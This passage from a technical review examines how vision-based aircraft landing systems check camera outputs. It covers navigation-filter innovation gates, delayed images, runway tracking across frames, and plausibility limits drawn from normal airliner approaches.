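The ranking of the tests reverses for a brief error. If a single image is wrong by four standard deviations, the single-image gate catches it 82% of the time and the block test about 15%. The cumulative total rises by only 3.5 and usually stays below its limit. A filter can run a single-image gate and a cumulative test together, but their false alarms add up.

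Adding squares instead of signed values catches errors that keep changing direction. The spacecraft filter does this for features it tracks across several images. For a feature with $c$ observations, it adds the squares of $2c-3$ independent numbers, because locating the feature uses up three of the $2c$ coordinates. It accepts the feature if the total is below half the 95% chi-square value. For ten observations, that limit is about 13.8, while the total for a good feature should average 17. If the stated covariances were exact, the filter would reject about two thirds of good features. The limit came from trial and error in simulations, so it suits that system's covariances and may not transfer to another.

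Correlated errors in successive images weaken all tests that accumulate evidence. The figures in the table assume that these errors are independent, but neighbouring images of a runway look alike, so their errors can be correlated. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further image, the block test raises false alarms about seven times as often as it would with independent errors.

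The filter also absorbs the errors it accepts, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose the camera is wrong by a steady one standard deviation and the gain is 0.1. Each accepted image moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the false position, so after ten images the innovation has shrunk to about a third. The error adds at most about 1.7 to the cumulative total, far below the limit of 5. To detect it, the check needs a prediction that recent images have not corrected, such as a separate inertial calculation that started several seconds earlier. An attacker who knows the limits could also keep the total just below them.

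### Images that arrive late

A filter that does not account for the image-processing delay can reject a good image as faulty. In the example, a delay of 0.2 seconds during a yaw of 3 degrees a second shifts the runway by 21 pixels, which is enough for the gate to reject the image.

The VISION project's filter avoids this by using the camera's trigger signal. According to *Vision-integrated navigation system for aircraft final approach*, the filter receives this signal immediately at each exposure, so it can start preparing the correction while the computer is still processing the image.

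The general method is to save the predicted state at the exposure time, $s$, and keep track of how errors in it affect the state at the present time, $t$. When the measurement arrives, the filter calculates the innovation and $S$ for time $s$, applies the gate, and then corrects the present state:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{new}}=\hat{x}_t+P_{t,s}H_s^{\top}S_s^{-1}\left(z_s-h(\hat{x}_s)\right)$$

The matrix $P_{t,s}$ links errors at the two times. For example, a speed error of 0.5 m/s in the saved state adds 0.1 m to the position error over 0.2 seconds, and the correction has to allow for that increase.

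PX4 instead stores up to 25 past states, covering 480 milliseconds. When a late measurement arrives, the filter returns to the exposure time, applies the measurement, and repeats all the later predictions and corrections in order. In one test with artificial delays, a camera position of 0.041 m arrived 368 milliseconds late. The estimate for the exposure time was 0.034 m, so the innovation was 7 mm. Comparing the measurement with the current estimate of 0.026 m would have given 15 mm, about twice as much. The filter also repeats the gate test for each stored measurement, so a late measurement can reverse an earlier acceptance or rejection.

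### Coasting after a rejection

While the filter rejects the camera's measurements, or receives none, it predicts the aircraft's motion from the inertial sensors alone, and its uncertainty grows. According to PX4's guide, random acceleration errors of strength $q$ increase the variance of speed by $qt$ and the variance of position by $qt^3/3$ over a time $t$.

With PX4's default $q$ of 0.02 m²/s³, ten seconds of coasting adds 6.7 m² to the position variance. If the example aircraft coasts from 2 km to 1.3 km and its height again starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, that standard deviation grows to 2.6 m and the vertical gate widens from about 2 m to 8 m. With a good navigation-grade IMU, $q$ could be much smaller and the gate would widen more slowly.

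The wider gate lets the filter accept correct images again after it has drifted, but it also admits larger errors. After the ten seconds in the example, an image that is wrong by 7 m would pass, and because the vertical gain is about 0.98, it would move the height estimate almost all the way to the wrong value. The filter can therefore accept a fault it first rejected if the fault lasts long enough. Requiring several images to agree before the filter uses the camera again protects against isolated errors, but not against a detector that keeps marking the same wrong runway.

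PX4 simulated a loss of vision on a drone that had no other source of relative position. The estimate stayed close to the last camera position for about 3 seconds, then drifted by about 60 cm over the next 7 seconds. The filter's speed estimate was wrong by about 0.1 m/s, so the position error grew steadily without images to correct it. When vision returned, the estimate jumped back by 60 cm. In a second run, the filter also received the drone's speed from satellite navigation, and the jump was only 2 cm. An aircraft that relies on its camera because satellite navigation has failed would not have that speed measurement.

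### When the filter is wrong and the camera is right

The gate can also reject measurements from a camera that is working properly. Suppose the filter's height estimate has an initial uncertainty of 0.5 m, and cloud then hides the runway for ten seconds. The estimate drifts at 0.3 m/s, but the filter's covariance implies that its vertical speed is accurate to 0.05 m/s. After ten seconds the height is wrong by 3 m, while the filter calculates an uncertainty of only 0.7 m. With a camera error of 0.5 m, $\gamma$ is 12, and the filter rejects the first correct image after the cloud.

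Waiting makes this worse because the real error grows faster than the gate. After 30 seconds, the height is wrong by 9 m and $\gamma$ is about 29. The gate grows too slowly because $Q$ is too small or the model leaves out some source of error.

A fixed-size gate has a similar weakness because it never widens. The drone filter in *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026) rejects position innovations above 0.35 m and vertical ones above 0.12 m. To avoid a lasting lockout, the system restarts a filter from the current measurement after three consecutive rejections. By default, PX4 resets its estimator after 3 seconds without an accepted measurement.

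These rules suit a small drone above a distinctive marker, but on an airliner they could undo the gate's protection. If the detector switches to a parallel runway, a camera at ten images a second produces three rejections in 0.3 seconds, and the filter would then use the wrong runway as its new starting point.

Before restarting, the system should check which source is wrong. If an altimeter that the filter doesn't already use agrees with the camera, the filter has probably drifted, but if it agrees with the filter, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This check works only for large disagreements because altimeters have errors of their own. On the Y-12F landing in the infrared-inertial trial, the typical height error was 3 to 4 m for the barometer and 4 to 5 m for the radio altimeter. Neither instrument can detect a sideways error, such as one caused by mistaking a parallel runway for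 the intended one.

### Errors that enter the sensor biases

An accepted camera error can also change the filter's estimates of its own sensors' steady errors, or biases. The covariance matrix links position errors to the biases that could have caused them, so each correction adjusts both estimates. Accurate camera measurements therefore improve the accelerometer bias estimates, which makes navigation without the camera more accurate, but the filter may treat a camera error as accelerometer bias.

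Suppose the camera's height error grows to 2 m over 20 seconds, following the same curve that an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² would produce. If the filter attributes all of it to the accelerometer, it has a false bias estimate of 0.01 m/s² and a speed error of 0.2 m/s. If the camera then fails completely, over the next 20 seconds the speed error adds 4 m and the false bias adds another 2 m, which brings the height error from 2 m to 8 m. Rejecting the camera at this point doesn't correct these errors, and if the camera recovers, the gate may reject its correct measurements.

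The filter can make this mistake more easily when its sensors are less accurate. *Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft with IMU-Camera Data Fusion*, an earlier VISION study by Grof, Bauer and colleagues, simulated accelerometer biases of up to 0.8 m/s², which the filter estimated well from correct images. But a bias of 0.8 m/s² changes the calculated position by 40 m over ten seconds, so a filter that has to allow for such biases can attribute a large camera error to the accelerometer. With the navigation-grade IMU that Thys and colleagues assume, a designer can set much narrower bounds on the biases.

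PX4 has a related problem with a different bias, the offset between satellite and camera positions. If the settings let this offset change too freely, one bad image that passes the gate can shift it. After the camera loses the pad, the drone then follows satellite positions corrected by the wrong offset. PX4's guide recommends making the offset change more slowly. The filter could also return to a state saved before the error, but PX4 keeps only half a second of history, which is too short for an error that builds up over 20 seconds.

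### What the trials measured

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed figures from a real approach in *Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing*. They recorded a Y-12F landing in fog and later ran the data through their filter. The approach took 59 seconds, from 500 feet down to 47. The inertial system was an Applanix AV510, and the reference combined inertial data with differential GPS, which uses a ground station to correct satellite errors.

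The table shows root-mean-square errors, with north and east errors combined into one horizontal figure. The distances are to the point where an assumed 3-degree path meets the ground. The camera-only results come from a standard pose solver that uses image features alone.

| Height | Distance | Camera and IMU: horizontal | Camera and IMU: height | Camera only: horizontal | Camera only: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
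| 500–200 ft | 2.9–1.2 km | 1.0 m | 0.06 m | 2.7 m | 0.70 m |
| 200–100 ft | 1.2–0.6 km | 0.7 m | 0.04 or 0.40 m | 1.7 m | 0.69 m |
| 100–60 ft | 580–350 m | 1.0 m | 0.05 m | 2.9 m | 0.76 m |
| 60–47 ft | 350–270 m | 1.0 m | 0.06 m | 3.7 m | 0.44 m |

The paper's height figures need caution, partly because it gives two different height errors between 200 and 100 feet. With the camera's focal length of about 1,010 pixels, 6 cm at a distance of 2 km spans only 0.03 pixels. A single image could hardly supply that accuracy, but the filter averages many images and also uses inertial data. The paper lists only one inertial system on the aircraft, so the reference probably shared some errors with the filter under test, and the comparison would not show them.

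The infrared system checks individual line segments instead of using an innovation gate. It discards any segment that lies outside a two-standard-deviation area around each predicted runway edge or is angled 3 degrees or more from the edge, then fits the runway to the remaining segments. This removes clutter, but the trial didn't include a false runway or measure how often the system discarded correct segments.

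Grof and colleagues tested their VISION filter in a simulation of a K-50 unmanned aircraft, with inertial measurements 100 times a second and images 10 times a second. They started the filter with errors of 5 m in position, 1 m/s in speed and 1 degree in orientation. Its estimates of speed and orientation settled close to the true values after 10 to 15 seconds. Its position estimate settled with an error of 3 to 5 m along the runway, 1 m across it and 2 m in height.

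These position errors appeared even without sensor noise or bias. The team traced them to its two simulation programs, which used different Earth models and so put the runway in slightly different places. As a result, the filter converged on a position with a constant error, as it would if a real runway database were slightly wrong. The team did not simulate image delays or test the rejection of measurements.

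The project's delayed filter also improved both navigation and fault detection in its first tests, which were simulations using real sensor data from a K50 drone, according to CORDIS's *enhancing flight safety during near ground operations*, a European Union summary of VISION. Gróf, Bauer and Watanabe (2022), in *Positioning of aircraft relative to unknown runway with delayed image data*, later added air data to the delayed images and inertial measurements.

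In May 2019, the German small-aircraft project C2Land landed a four-seat Diamond DA42 at a small Austrian airport without help from the pilot (Air & Space, *Automated Landings—Even at Small Airports—Are About to Get Easier*). The system used visible and infrared images together with GPS, and Thys and colleagues count the project's flights among the most advanced demonstrations of vision-based navigation. In *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System*, Hecker, Angermann and colleagues (2019) also used the camera to check the aircraft's main navigation system, which is the reverse of checking the camera against the aircraft's motion. The landing showed that the guidance worked with a healthy camera, but testing the gate would require deliberately false camera outputs.

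In a drone test, PX4's developers added random offsets of up to 1 m in either direction to one horizontal coordinate of the camera's position for 6 seconds. The gate repeatedly rejected that coordinate, and the estimate did not follow it. The filter kept using the other two coordinates, which were still correct. On a runway approach, a detector that has picked the wrong runway may get all three coordinates wrong, so a filter that rejects only the one outside its limit could keep using two wrong ones. Random offsets are also among the easier errors for a single-image gate to catch. An offset that grew smoothly from zero would have been a harder test.

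## What does following the runway from frame to frame add to checking each frame alone?

A landing system can test a vision model's output before it reaches the navigation filter. The simplest test checks the output from one image against the known shape of the runway. Earlier mistakes can't affect this test because it uses no history, but it accepts any wrong answer that has the shape of the right runway. Following the runway through successive images catches some of these wrong answers, but a tracker that starts on the wrong object tends to keep finding it.

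### Checking one image against the runway's shape

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained a neural network to mark the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. As in the Airbus system, the solver searches for the pose that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the marks and the projected corners, with each difference scaled by its uncertainty. The smallest sum it finds, $q$, measures how badly the marks fit the runway's shape.

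The calculation of $q$ resembles that of the filter's $\gamma$, except that it compares the marks with a pose fitted to those same marks instead of one predicted from earlier data. Fitting the six pose parameters to eight coordinates leaves two degrees of freedom, so $q$ has the same chi-square distribution as a single corner's $\gamma$, and a limit of 9.21 again rejects 1% of correct images. Satellite receivers use a similar method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to detect a faulty satellite signal.

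The team trained three networks on 10,093 images from the Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD) dataset and validated them on 1,261. The best network had an average error of 0.5 pixels, and the one chosen for the remaining tests had 0.8. Its uncertainty estimates were slightly too small, and the team suggests enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

On the network's normal outputs, $q$ closely followed the expected distribution. The team then imitated a mistake the network sometimes makes by shifting the far end of every marked runway by 184 m. This raised $q$ clearly above its normal values, but the paper shows the result only as a graph and gives no detection rate for a particular limit on $q$. Each image was a crop that already contained the runway, so the test didn't cover the choice of which object to mark.

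### Errors that a pose can absorb

The test measures only the part of an error that no change in pose can reproduce. The example camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. When it is 2 km from the threshold and about 120 m up, the near edge of a 3 km runway appears 120 pixels below the horizon and the far edge 48 pixels below it. If the model marks the far edge 2 pixels too low, the solver can match all four marks almost exactly by placing the aircraft 3.3 m too low and tilting the camera by 0.1 degrees, so $q$ hardly changes despite the height error.

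In this example, placing the far end 184 m too close would also move it about 2 pixels down and make it 0.7 pixels wider. Only the widening conflicts with the runway's shape, and half-pixel errors in the corners could hide it. The clear separation on LARD may therefore not hold for a distant runway at this resolution.

Bruvik and colleagues give the general rule that, with $n$ points and $m$ unknowns, the test can guard against simultaneous faults in at most $n-m/2$ points. With four corners and the six unknowns of a full pose, it can guard against one faulty corner, but not against an error in both far corners. If the inertial system supplies the orientation, $m$ falls to three and the test can guard against two faulty corners. In the example, the solver could then no longer mask the 2-pixel error by adjusting the camera's tilt.

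They also calculate protection levels, which are limits on the position error. The probability of the error exceeding the limit without warning should be very small (here set at 1 in 100,000). For a runway 2 km away and corner errors of one pixel, the limit along the runway is more than 700 m if the solver estimates the orientation, and less than 140 m if it receives the orientation from another source and treats it as exact. At 1 km, with the orientation estimated, increasing the number of points from four to 30 lowers the limit from over 400 m to under 26 m.

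But extra points can't help if they all lie on the wrong object. If the model marks a parallel runway of the same size, every point fits, and the calculated position is wrong by the distance between the two runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that are perfectly correlated across all the points.

### Following each corner

A tracker adds the missing history. For each new image, it works through four steps:

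1. The computer predicts where each corner should appear, using the aircraft's last estimated state and the IMU's measurements since then. In the earlier 2 km example, the prediction and the mark together have a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels sideways and 0.7 vertically, so three standard deviations cover about 5 pixels and 2 pixels. Without gyroscopes, the tracker would also have to allow for a possible yaw, and 3 degrees a second moves the runway 10 pixels in a tenth of a second.
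2. The vision model searches a region around the predicted runway. This region has to extend well beyond the corners' margins, because the model needs some of the surroundings to recognise a runway.
3. The computer pairs the new marks with the tracked corners, choosing the pairing with the smallest total $\gamma$ and leaving out any mark beyond the gate. The corner of a taxiway 20 pixels to one side would have a $\gamma$ of 160, far too large to match.
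4. Each matched mark corrects its corner's track. A corner without a match keeps its predicted position, and the computer deletes the track after a set number of misses.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a paper on cameras in road vehicles, points out that allowing for missed detections keeps an occasional detector failure from ending a good track. At ten images a second, an allowance of five missed images covers half a second.

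If the tracker smooths the corner positions, their errors become correlated from one image to the next, which is why the Airbus system does not use tracking. A designer can limit this problem by using the track only to choose the search region and test the new corner positions, and sending those positions to the filter unsmoothed.

### Faults that appear between images

Detectors often miss an object, or mark it with low confidence, just after marking it with high confidence. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool that monitors vision systems while they run, includes rules for such faults. A single-image test passes images in which the marks fit and has nothing to test when the marks are missing, but following the runway across images also reveals the gaps. A runway that goes undetected in every third image suggests that the model can't detect it reliably in that scene, even if the remaining marks fit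 perfectly.

Another of the tool's rules requires the box around an object to overlap its box in the previous image by more than 30%. If overlap means the shared area divided by the combined area, a runway 45 pixels wide can jump 24 pixels sideways, or 24 m at 2 km, before it breaks the rule. With the IMU's prediction, the limit can be about 5 pixels. A switch to a parallel runway 400 m to the side moves the marks by 400 pixels and breaks both limits, even though the marks in each image form a perfect runway.

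*PerceMon* also warns that when boxes jump, a tracker may attach the new object to the old object's track. The gate in the third step prevents this at first. But if the detector stays on the second runway, the computer deletes the original track once it has used up its allowed misses. The system should then treat the second runway as a new, unconfirmed object instead of continuing the approach on it.

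Tracking also helps when one corner moves relative to the others. The single-image test can detect that a corner is misplaced but can't identify which one, because the fit leaves only two numbers over, and a shift in any one corner's two coordinates could account for them. The tracks show which corner has jumped, so the system can discard it and calculate the position from the other three.

### What the runway trackers achieved

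Yu and colleagues tested their inertial-aided detector on near-infrared images from the modified Y-12. Like the Y-12F system, it searches only around the predicted runway and keeps the line segments that agree with the predicted edges. Between altitudes of 90 m and 40 m, the position errors stayed within 1 m. Below 40 m they fluctuated because the image contained more interfering lines and small marking errors had a larger effect.

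A few corners give a pose solver little data, so the team surveyed 16 points at the airport. The system calculated each point's position in the image by projecting it from the inertial pose, then shifting it by the offset between the detected and projected corners. Using 16 points instead of eight reduced the distance error at 200 feet from 0.05% to 0.03%, but raised it at 60 feet from 1.75% to 2.65%.

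Points calculated in this way are not new observations of the runway. They also make the camera's position estimate depend partly on the inertial estimate, so if the inertial estimate is wrong, the camera's estimate will share some of its error. A check that compares the two would then find less disagreement than it should.

*Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation* (Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) instead used video simulated with the LARD image generator. The test set covers 79 runways at 40 airports, with about 31 images for each, taken at distances from 5.6 km down to 150 m. A detector finds the runway in the first image, a tracker called LoRAT follows it through the rest, and another network marks the runway's corners in a crop around the tracked box.

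The tracker found the runway only slightly more often than a detector that searched each image separately, but it framed the runway much more accurately. Its box overlapped the true one by at least half in 92.8% of cases, compared with 91.9% for the detector. When the required overlap was three quarters, the figures were 85.8% and 62.9%.

The position estimates were inaccurate even when the runway was framed accurately. In the two videos the team used to test position, the average distance errors were about 590 m and 740 m. With the true corners, the same solver's errors were only about 56 m and 130 m, so most of the error came from inaccurate corner marks.

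In the simulated approaches, the aircraft also flew straight down a 3-degree path without shaking or moving sideways, so the tracker was not tested in turbulence. The images were about 175 m apart, or 2.5 seconds of flight at 70 m/s, whereas a real camera would record dozens of images in that time.

### When the tracker starts on the wrong object

Ferreira and colleagues also tested how accurate the first detection has to be. They moved the first box, which measured about 75 pixels from corner to corner, diagonally away from the runway and let the tracker continue from there. The success score summarises how well the tracked boxes overlap the true ones.

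| Displacement of the first box | Success score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1% |
| 75 pixels | 79.8% |
| 100 pixels | 78.5% |
| 125 pixels | 67.6% |
| 150 pixels | 31.1% |

The size of the search region probably explains the collapse. In training, the tracker searched a region four times the size of the previous box. For a 75-pixel box, the corner of that region is 150 pixels from the centre, so a 150-pixel displacement puts the runway at the corner.

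At 100 pixels the tracker usually recovered, even though the first box no longer overlapped the runway. It would be less likely to recover if the first box were on a second runway, because that runway would match closely in the next image. Suppose two parallel runways are 400 m apart and the aircraft is 4 km away. In the example camera they appear 200 pixels apart, and each is about 22 pixels wide. A region four times as wide as the wrong runway extends only about 45 pixels to each side, so it never includes the correct runway.

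If the system is following the wrong runway, each new image seems to confirm the mistake, because that runway's corners also move smoothly. The filter's predictions agree too if its starting position came from the same camera. Detecting the error requires information that doesn't come from the camera, such as an inertial position carried over from before satellite navigation failed. That position would have to be accurate to well under 400 m.

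A narrow search region can also exclude the correct runway, even if the tracker started on it. Ferreira and colleagues add a margin of 0.2 times the box size before they mark the corners, which is 9 pixels for a runway 45 pixels wide. If a system centred a crop of that size on the inertial prediction, an orientation error of half a degree would shift the crop by 17 pixels and cut off part of the runway. The model might then find nothing, which the system would detect, or it might mark a taxiway edge inside the crop, and the resulting position could pull the filter's estimate further from the true one. Enlarging the region as the filter's uncertainty grows helps only if the filter calculates that uncertainty realistically.

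### Searching the whole image again

To break the loop, the system can periodically run a detector over the whole image without using the track or the predicted position. *When Trackers Fail* (2026), which covers object tracking in general video, uses a vision-language model as a verifier and instructs it to find the target in the whole image before considering the tracker's box, so the box is less likely to influence the search. But the verifier recognises the target from marked example images. If a landing system took its example from a first image in which the detector had already chosen the wrong runway, the verifier would approve the wrong track, so the reference should come from the airport database instead.

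Searching a full image for the runway takes time. LARD images have about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, roughly 120 times as many as the 224-by-224 crops that Valentin and colleagues used. Their networks process 30 to 60 crops a second on a laptop. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a full image would take 2 to 4 seconds, during which the aircraft would fly 140 to 280 m. Shrinking the image to a third of its width and height makes the search nine times faster, but it also reduces a runway 45 pixels wide to 15 pixels, which may be enough to find the runway but not to measure its position well.

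The full search is also less reliable. When Ferreira and colleagues trained their corner network on full images, it missed about 7% of runways, compared with 1% when they trained it on crops. One failed search is therefore weak evidence that a track is wrong, and a system that stopped using the camera after each failure would reject many correct outputs. Requiring two failures in a row would reduce false rejections to about 0.5% of pairs of searches if the misses were independent, but successive images look alike, so the real rate would probably be higher.

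Repeating the search doesn't help if the detector selects the same wrong runway every time. A safer design would keep every runway the detector finds and compare their arrangement with the database. If the image shows two parallel runways and the aircraft should land on the left one, a track on the right one is wrong even if its corners fit well.

### What carries over from road vehicles

Self-driving car researchers have developed checks on how tracked objects behave over time. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, which classifies an object using only the sequence of boxes around it. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, learns how the boxes of cars, pedestrians and other road users typically change. If the vision model labels an object a person but the object's boxes change like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.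 It needs about five images and falsely flags about 5% of objects in ordinary driving video.

PercepGuard became harder to deceive when it also used the speed of the car carrying the camera. A car ahead travelling at that same speed stays almost still in the image, and so does a pedestrian seen from a parked car. Only the speed of the car carrying the camera distinguishes the two cases. A landing check needs the aircraft's measured motion for the same reason.

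*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) also checks an object's parts. It uses a separate algorithm to find parts such as a car's wheels or a person's limbs, then matches each set of parts to a tracked box. A box without parts, or parts without a box, suggests that something has misled the tracker. A second network checks that the parts move plausibly over time. In tests, the system detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29%. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also uses consistency over space and time to detect spoofed sensor data.

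Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of check a universal defence in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, but *FlyTrap* (2025) measured a far lower detection rate for PercepGuard against an attack designed to look consistent.

A runway is easier to check than a car because it doesn't move. A car may brake or turn, so a road system has to learn a range of plausible behaviour and accept all of it. A runway's motion in the image depends only on the aircraft's motion and the geometry, so a landing system can calculate it and set much tighter limits. Some false runways would fail at once, such as a reflection in the windscreen that stays in the same place in the image while the aircraft yaws.

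However, motion can't distinguish one stationary object from another. A taxiway, a straight road and a parallel runway all move through the image as fixed objects should. Checking for the runway's markings is a more promising way to tell them apart. A runway has stripes at its threshold and a painted number, and parallel runways also have a letter, such as L for left or R for right. A separate algorithm could look for these markings where the tracked corners imply they should be. A wrong letter would show that the tracked runway is the wrong one, even if everything else fits.

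The painted characters are hard to read because the camera views them at a shallow angle. In the United States they are 60 feet (18 m) long, but from 2 km away on a normal approach they are only about one pixel high in the example camera's image. At 500 m from the threshold, about 7 seconds before the aircraft crosses it, they are about 6 pixels high and might be readable.

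## What can be checked from the way aircraft normally fly an approach?

Some camera outputs are wrong whatever the sensors measure, because they imply a path no airliner could fly. Others imply an approach that is possible but unusual, which is a weaker reason to reject them.

### What an airliner can do and what it normally does

In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's inputs and prevent extreme manoeuvres. Airbus (2023) lists several limits, including those on bank angle, roll rate, pitch and vertical acceleration. FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, written for a flight simulator, gives the Airbus A320's limits as 67 degrees of bank and, with the flaps out, a load factor between 0 and 2 g. The load factor is lift divided by weight, so steady flight is 1 g, and 2 g accelerates the aircraft upwards at 9.8 m/s². These protections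 remain after any single failure, but certain multiple failures can disable them.

The wing's maximum lift also sets a limit. It grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stall speed can produce lift of at most 1.3², or about 1.7, times its weight. EASA's *CS 25.143 General*, a European certification rule, requires an electronic limiter to allow at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, but only where the wing can produce that much lift.

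Crews normally fly within much narrower limits. Airbus' *Flying Stabilized Approaches*, a briefing note for crews last revised in 2006, sets a stabilisation height of 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear conditions. Below that height, one pilot calls out if the descent exceeds 1,000 feet per minute or the bank exceeds 7 degrees. FAA guidance quoted by Boldmethod, a pilot training site, attributes the descent limit to a limit of human perception that is the same for every type of aircraft, so it has little to do with what the aircraft can do. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2023) proposes a limit of 3 knots for sideways speed.

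Real approaches sometimes far exceed these figures. The Airbus note records banks of up to 40 degrees and headings 20 degrees away from the runway. Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 3* describes a Southwest Airlines flight into Burbank that, at 1,000 feet, was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at three times the stable-approach limit.

The table lists candidate limits for an A320 flying at 70 m/s with its flaps out. The extremes come from airliners of various types.

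| Quantity | Normal limit | Extreme on real approaches | Limit of the aircraft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 5 knots below to 10 above target | 70 knots above reference speed | Stall speed, as a minimum | Airbus |
| Descent rate | 5.1 m/s | About 15 m/s | No single figure | Airbus, Aviation Week |
| Change in descent rate | None set | – | 9.8 m/s² either way | FlyByWire |
| Bank angle | 7° | 40° | 67° | Airbus, FlyByWire |
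| Change in bank angle | None set | – | Set by the flight computers | Airbus |
| Lateral speed | 1.5 m/s | 24 m/s | No single figure | Shoouri and colleagues; extreme calculated from a 20° heading difference |
| Change in lateral speed | 1.2 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² | 18 m/s² | Calculated from bank angle and load factor |
| Turn rate | 1° per second | 7° per second | 15° per second | Calculated from lateral acceleration |

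In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the sideways acceleration is $g\tan\phi$, and the turn rate is that acceleration divided by the speed. The figures in the fourth column are generous because they assume 2 g of lift at 67 degrees of bank, which is more than the wing could produce at a normal approach speed. A designer could replace the extremes with statistics from airline service, which *Statistical Loads Data for the Airbus A-320 Aircraft in Commercial Operations* (Rustenburg, Skinn and Tipps, 2002) provides for this aircraft.

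### Using the two kinds of limit

Camera noise can break even a physical limit. A check can estimate vertical acceleration from three heights spaced a time $T$ apart:

$$a\approx\frac{h_3-2h_2+h_1}{T^2}$$

If each height has an independent error of $\sigma$, the acceleration has an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/T^2$. In the 2 km example, a half-pixel error in the image gives a height error of 0.5 m. With heights a tenth of a second apart, the typical error in acceleration is about 120 m/s², twelve times the aircraft's limit, so the check would reject nearly every correct output. With heights one second apart, the error falls to 1.2 m/s² and the limit becomes usable.

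Even then, a sudden 5 m shift in height implies an acceleration of only 5 m/s² and passes, although the IMU-based test would catch it. Physical limits are more useful as a backup if the IMU fails, or for discarding absurd solutions such as a position below the ground.

With limits based on normal approaches, real breaches can greatly outnumber false ones. If one approach in 50 really exceeds a limit, and the camera falsely shows a breach on one approach in 10,000, then the camera is correct in about 200 of every 201 alarms.

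Rejecting the camera in those cases would also remove guidance at a bad time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB (1995)) describes a 1995 incident in which an A320 approached Washington in gusty wind. Below 200 feet, it rolled left and right by up to 30 degrees while the captain's full sidestick movements failed to control it, and the crew went around. A check that discarded any output showing more than 7 degrees of bank would have rejected correct output when the aircraft was hardest to fly. A rule that the aircraft must keep descending would also reject correct output during any go-around.

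### Predicting motion from the autopilot's commands

The commands sent to the controls allow a narrower prediction. A computer feeds these commands into a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict its response, then compares that prediction with the camera's output. Shoouri and colleagues use a model with twelve variables for position, orientation and motion, and four inputs: throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder.

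A simple version for sideways motion shows how this works. Suppose the autopilot commands a bank angle $\phi_c$, and the aircraft approaches it with a response time $T_\phi$:

$$\dot{\phi}=\frac{\phi_c-\phi}{T_\phi},\qquad \dot{v}_y=g\tan\phi,\qquad \dot{y}=v_y$$

Here $v_y$ is the sideways speed and $y$ the sideways position. With a response time of 1.5 seconds and a command of 5 degrees, the aircraft moves only 8 cm in the first second but 3.5 m in four seconds. At 2 km, these movements shift the runway by 0.08 and 3.5 pixels in the example camera's image. If the marked runway shifts by 3 pixels within the first second, the autopilot's command can't explain it.

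However, wind could explain some of it, and the model of Shoouri and colleagues assumes no wind. The model also has to match the aircraft's configuration. The A320 at Washington had its flaps at 20 degrees, a setting that made its handling "more crisp", according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. The controls also change during the approach. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws* explains that below 100 feet, the computers switch to a more direct link between the sidestick and the pitch controls to help the pilot flare for landing.

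The IMU measures the effects of wind, flaps and control changes, whereas a model based on the control commands has to predict them. On an airliner with a good IMU, the commands therefore add little precision, but they provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the inertial sensors. A 2018 system for drones by Choi and colleagues compares the drone's measured state with the state its control model predicts.

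The commands depend on the camera, though. If the camera wrongly places an aircraft 10 m left of the centreline, the autopilot steers right. The camera then shows the offset shrinking as the model predicts, and the check passes while the aircraft moves away from the centreline.

### Testing a set of landing rules

Shoouri and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, wrote formal rules for a safe approach and searched for conditions in which an automatic landing system would break them. They used temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The paper first calls it linear temporal logic and later signal temporal logic, a form designed for continuously changing quantities such as speed. The complete requirement is

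$$(\Phi_1\land\Phi_2\land\Phi_3\land\Phi_4\land\Phi_5)\;\mathcal{U}\;(h\le h_f)$$

All five rules have to hold until ($\mathcal{U}$) the height $h$ falls to $h_f$, which is about 5 m.

| Rule | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| $\Phi_1$, forward speed | 5 knots below to 10 knots above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| $\Phi_2$, lateral speed | Up to 3 knots either way |
| $\Phi_3$, descent rate | From zero to twice the rate for a 3-degree path |
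| $\Phi_4$, lateral position | Within 2 degrees of the centreline, measured from a point 3,048 m beyond the threshold |
| $\Phi_5$, height | Between paths of 2.3 and 3.7 degrees, with an allowance of 305 m either way for the touchdown point |

The descent limit depends on speed, so it suits different types of aircraft. The FAA's rule of thumb for a 3-degree path is to multiply the ground speed in knots by 5 to get the descent rate in feet per minute. At 200 knots, an aircraft on a normal path already descends at the fixed limit of 1,000 feet per minute.

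The position rules are very loose. At the threshold, $\Phi_4$ allows an aircraft to be 106 m from the centreline, far outside a 45 m wide runway. At 2 km, $\Phi_5$ allows any height from 80 to 169 m. If used to check a camera, these rules would catch a switch to a runway 400 m away but miss many dangerous errors.

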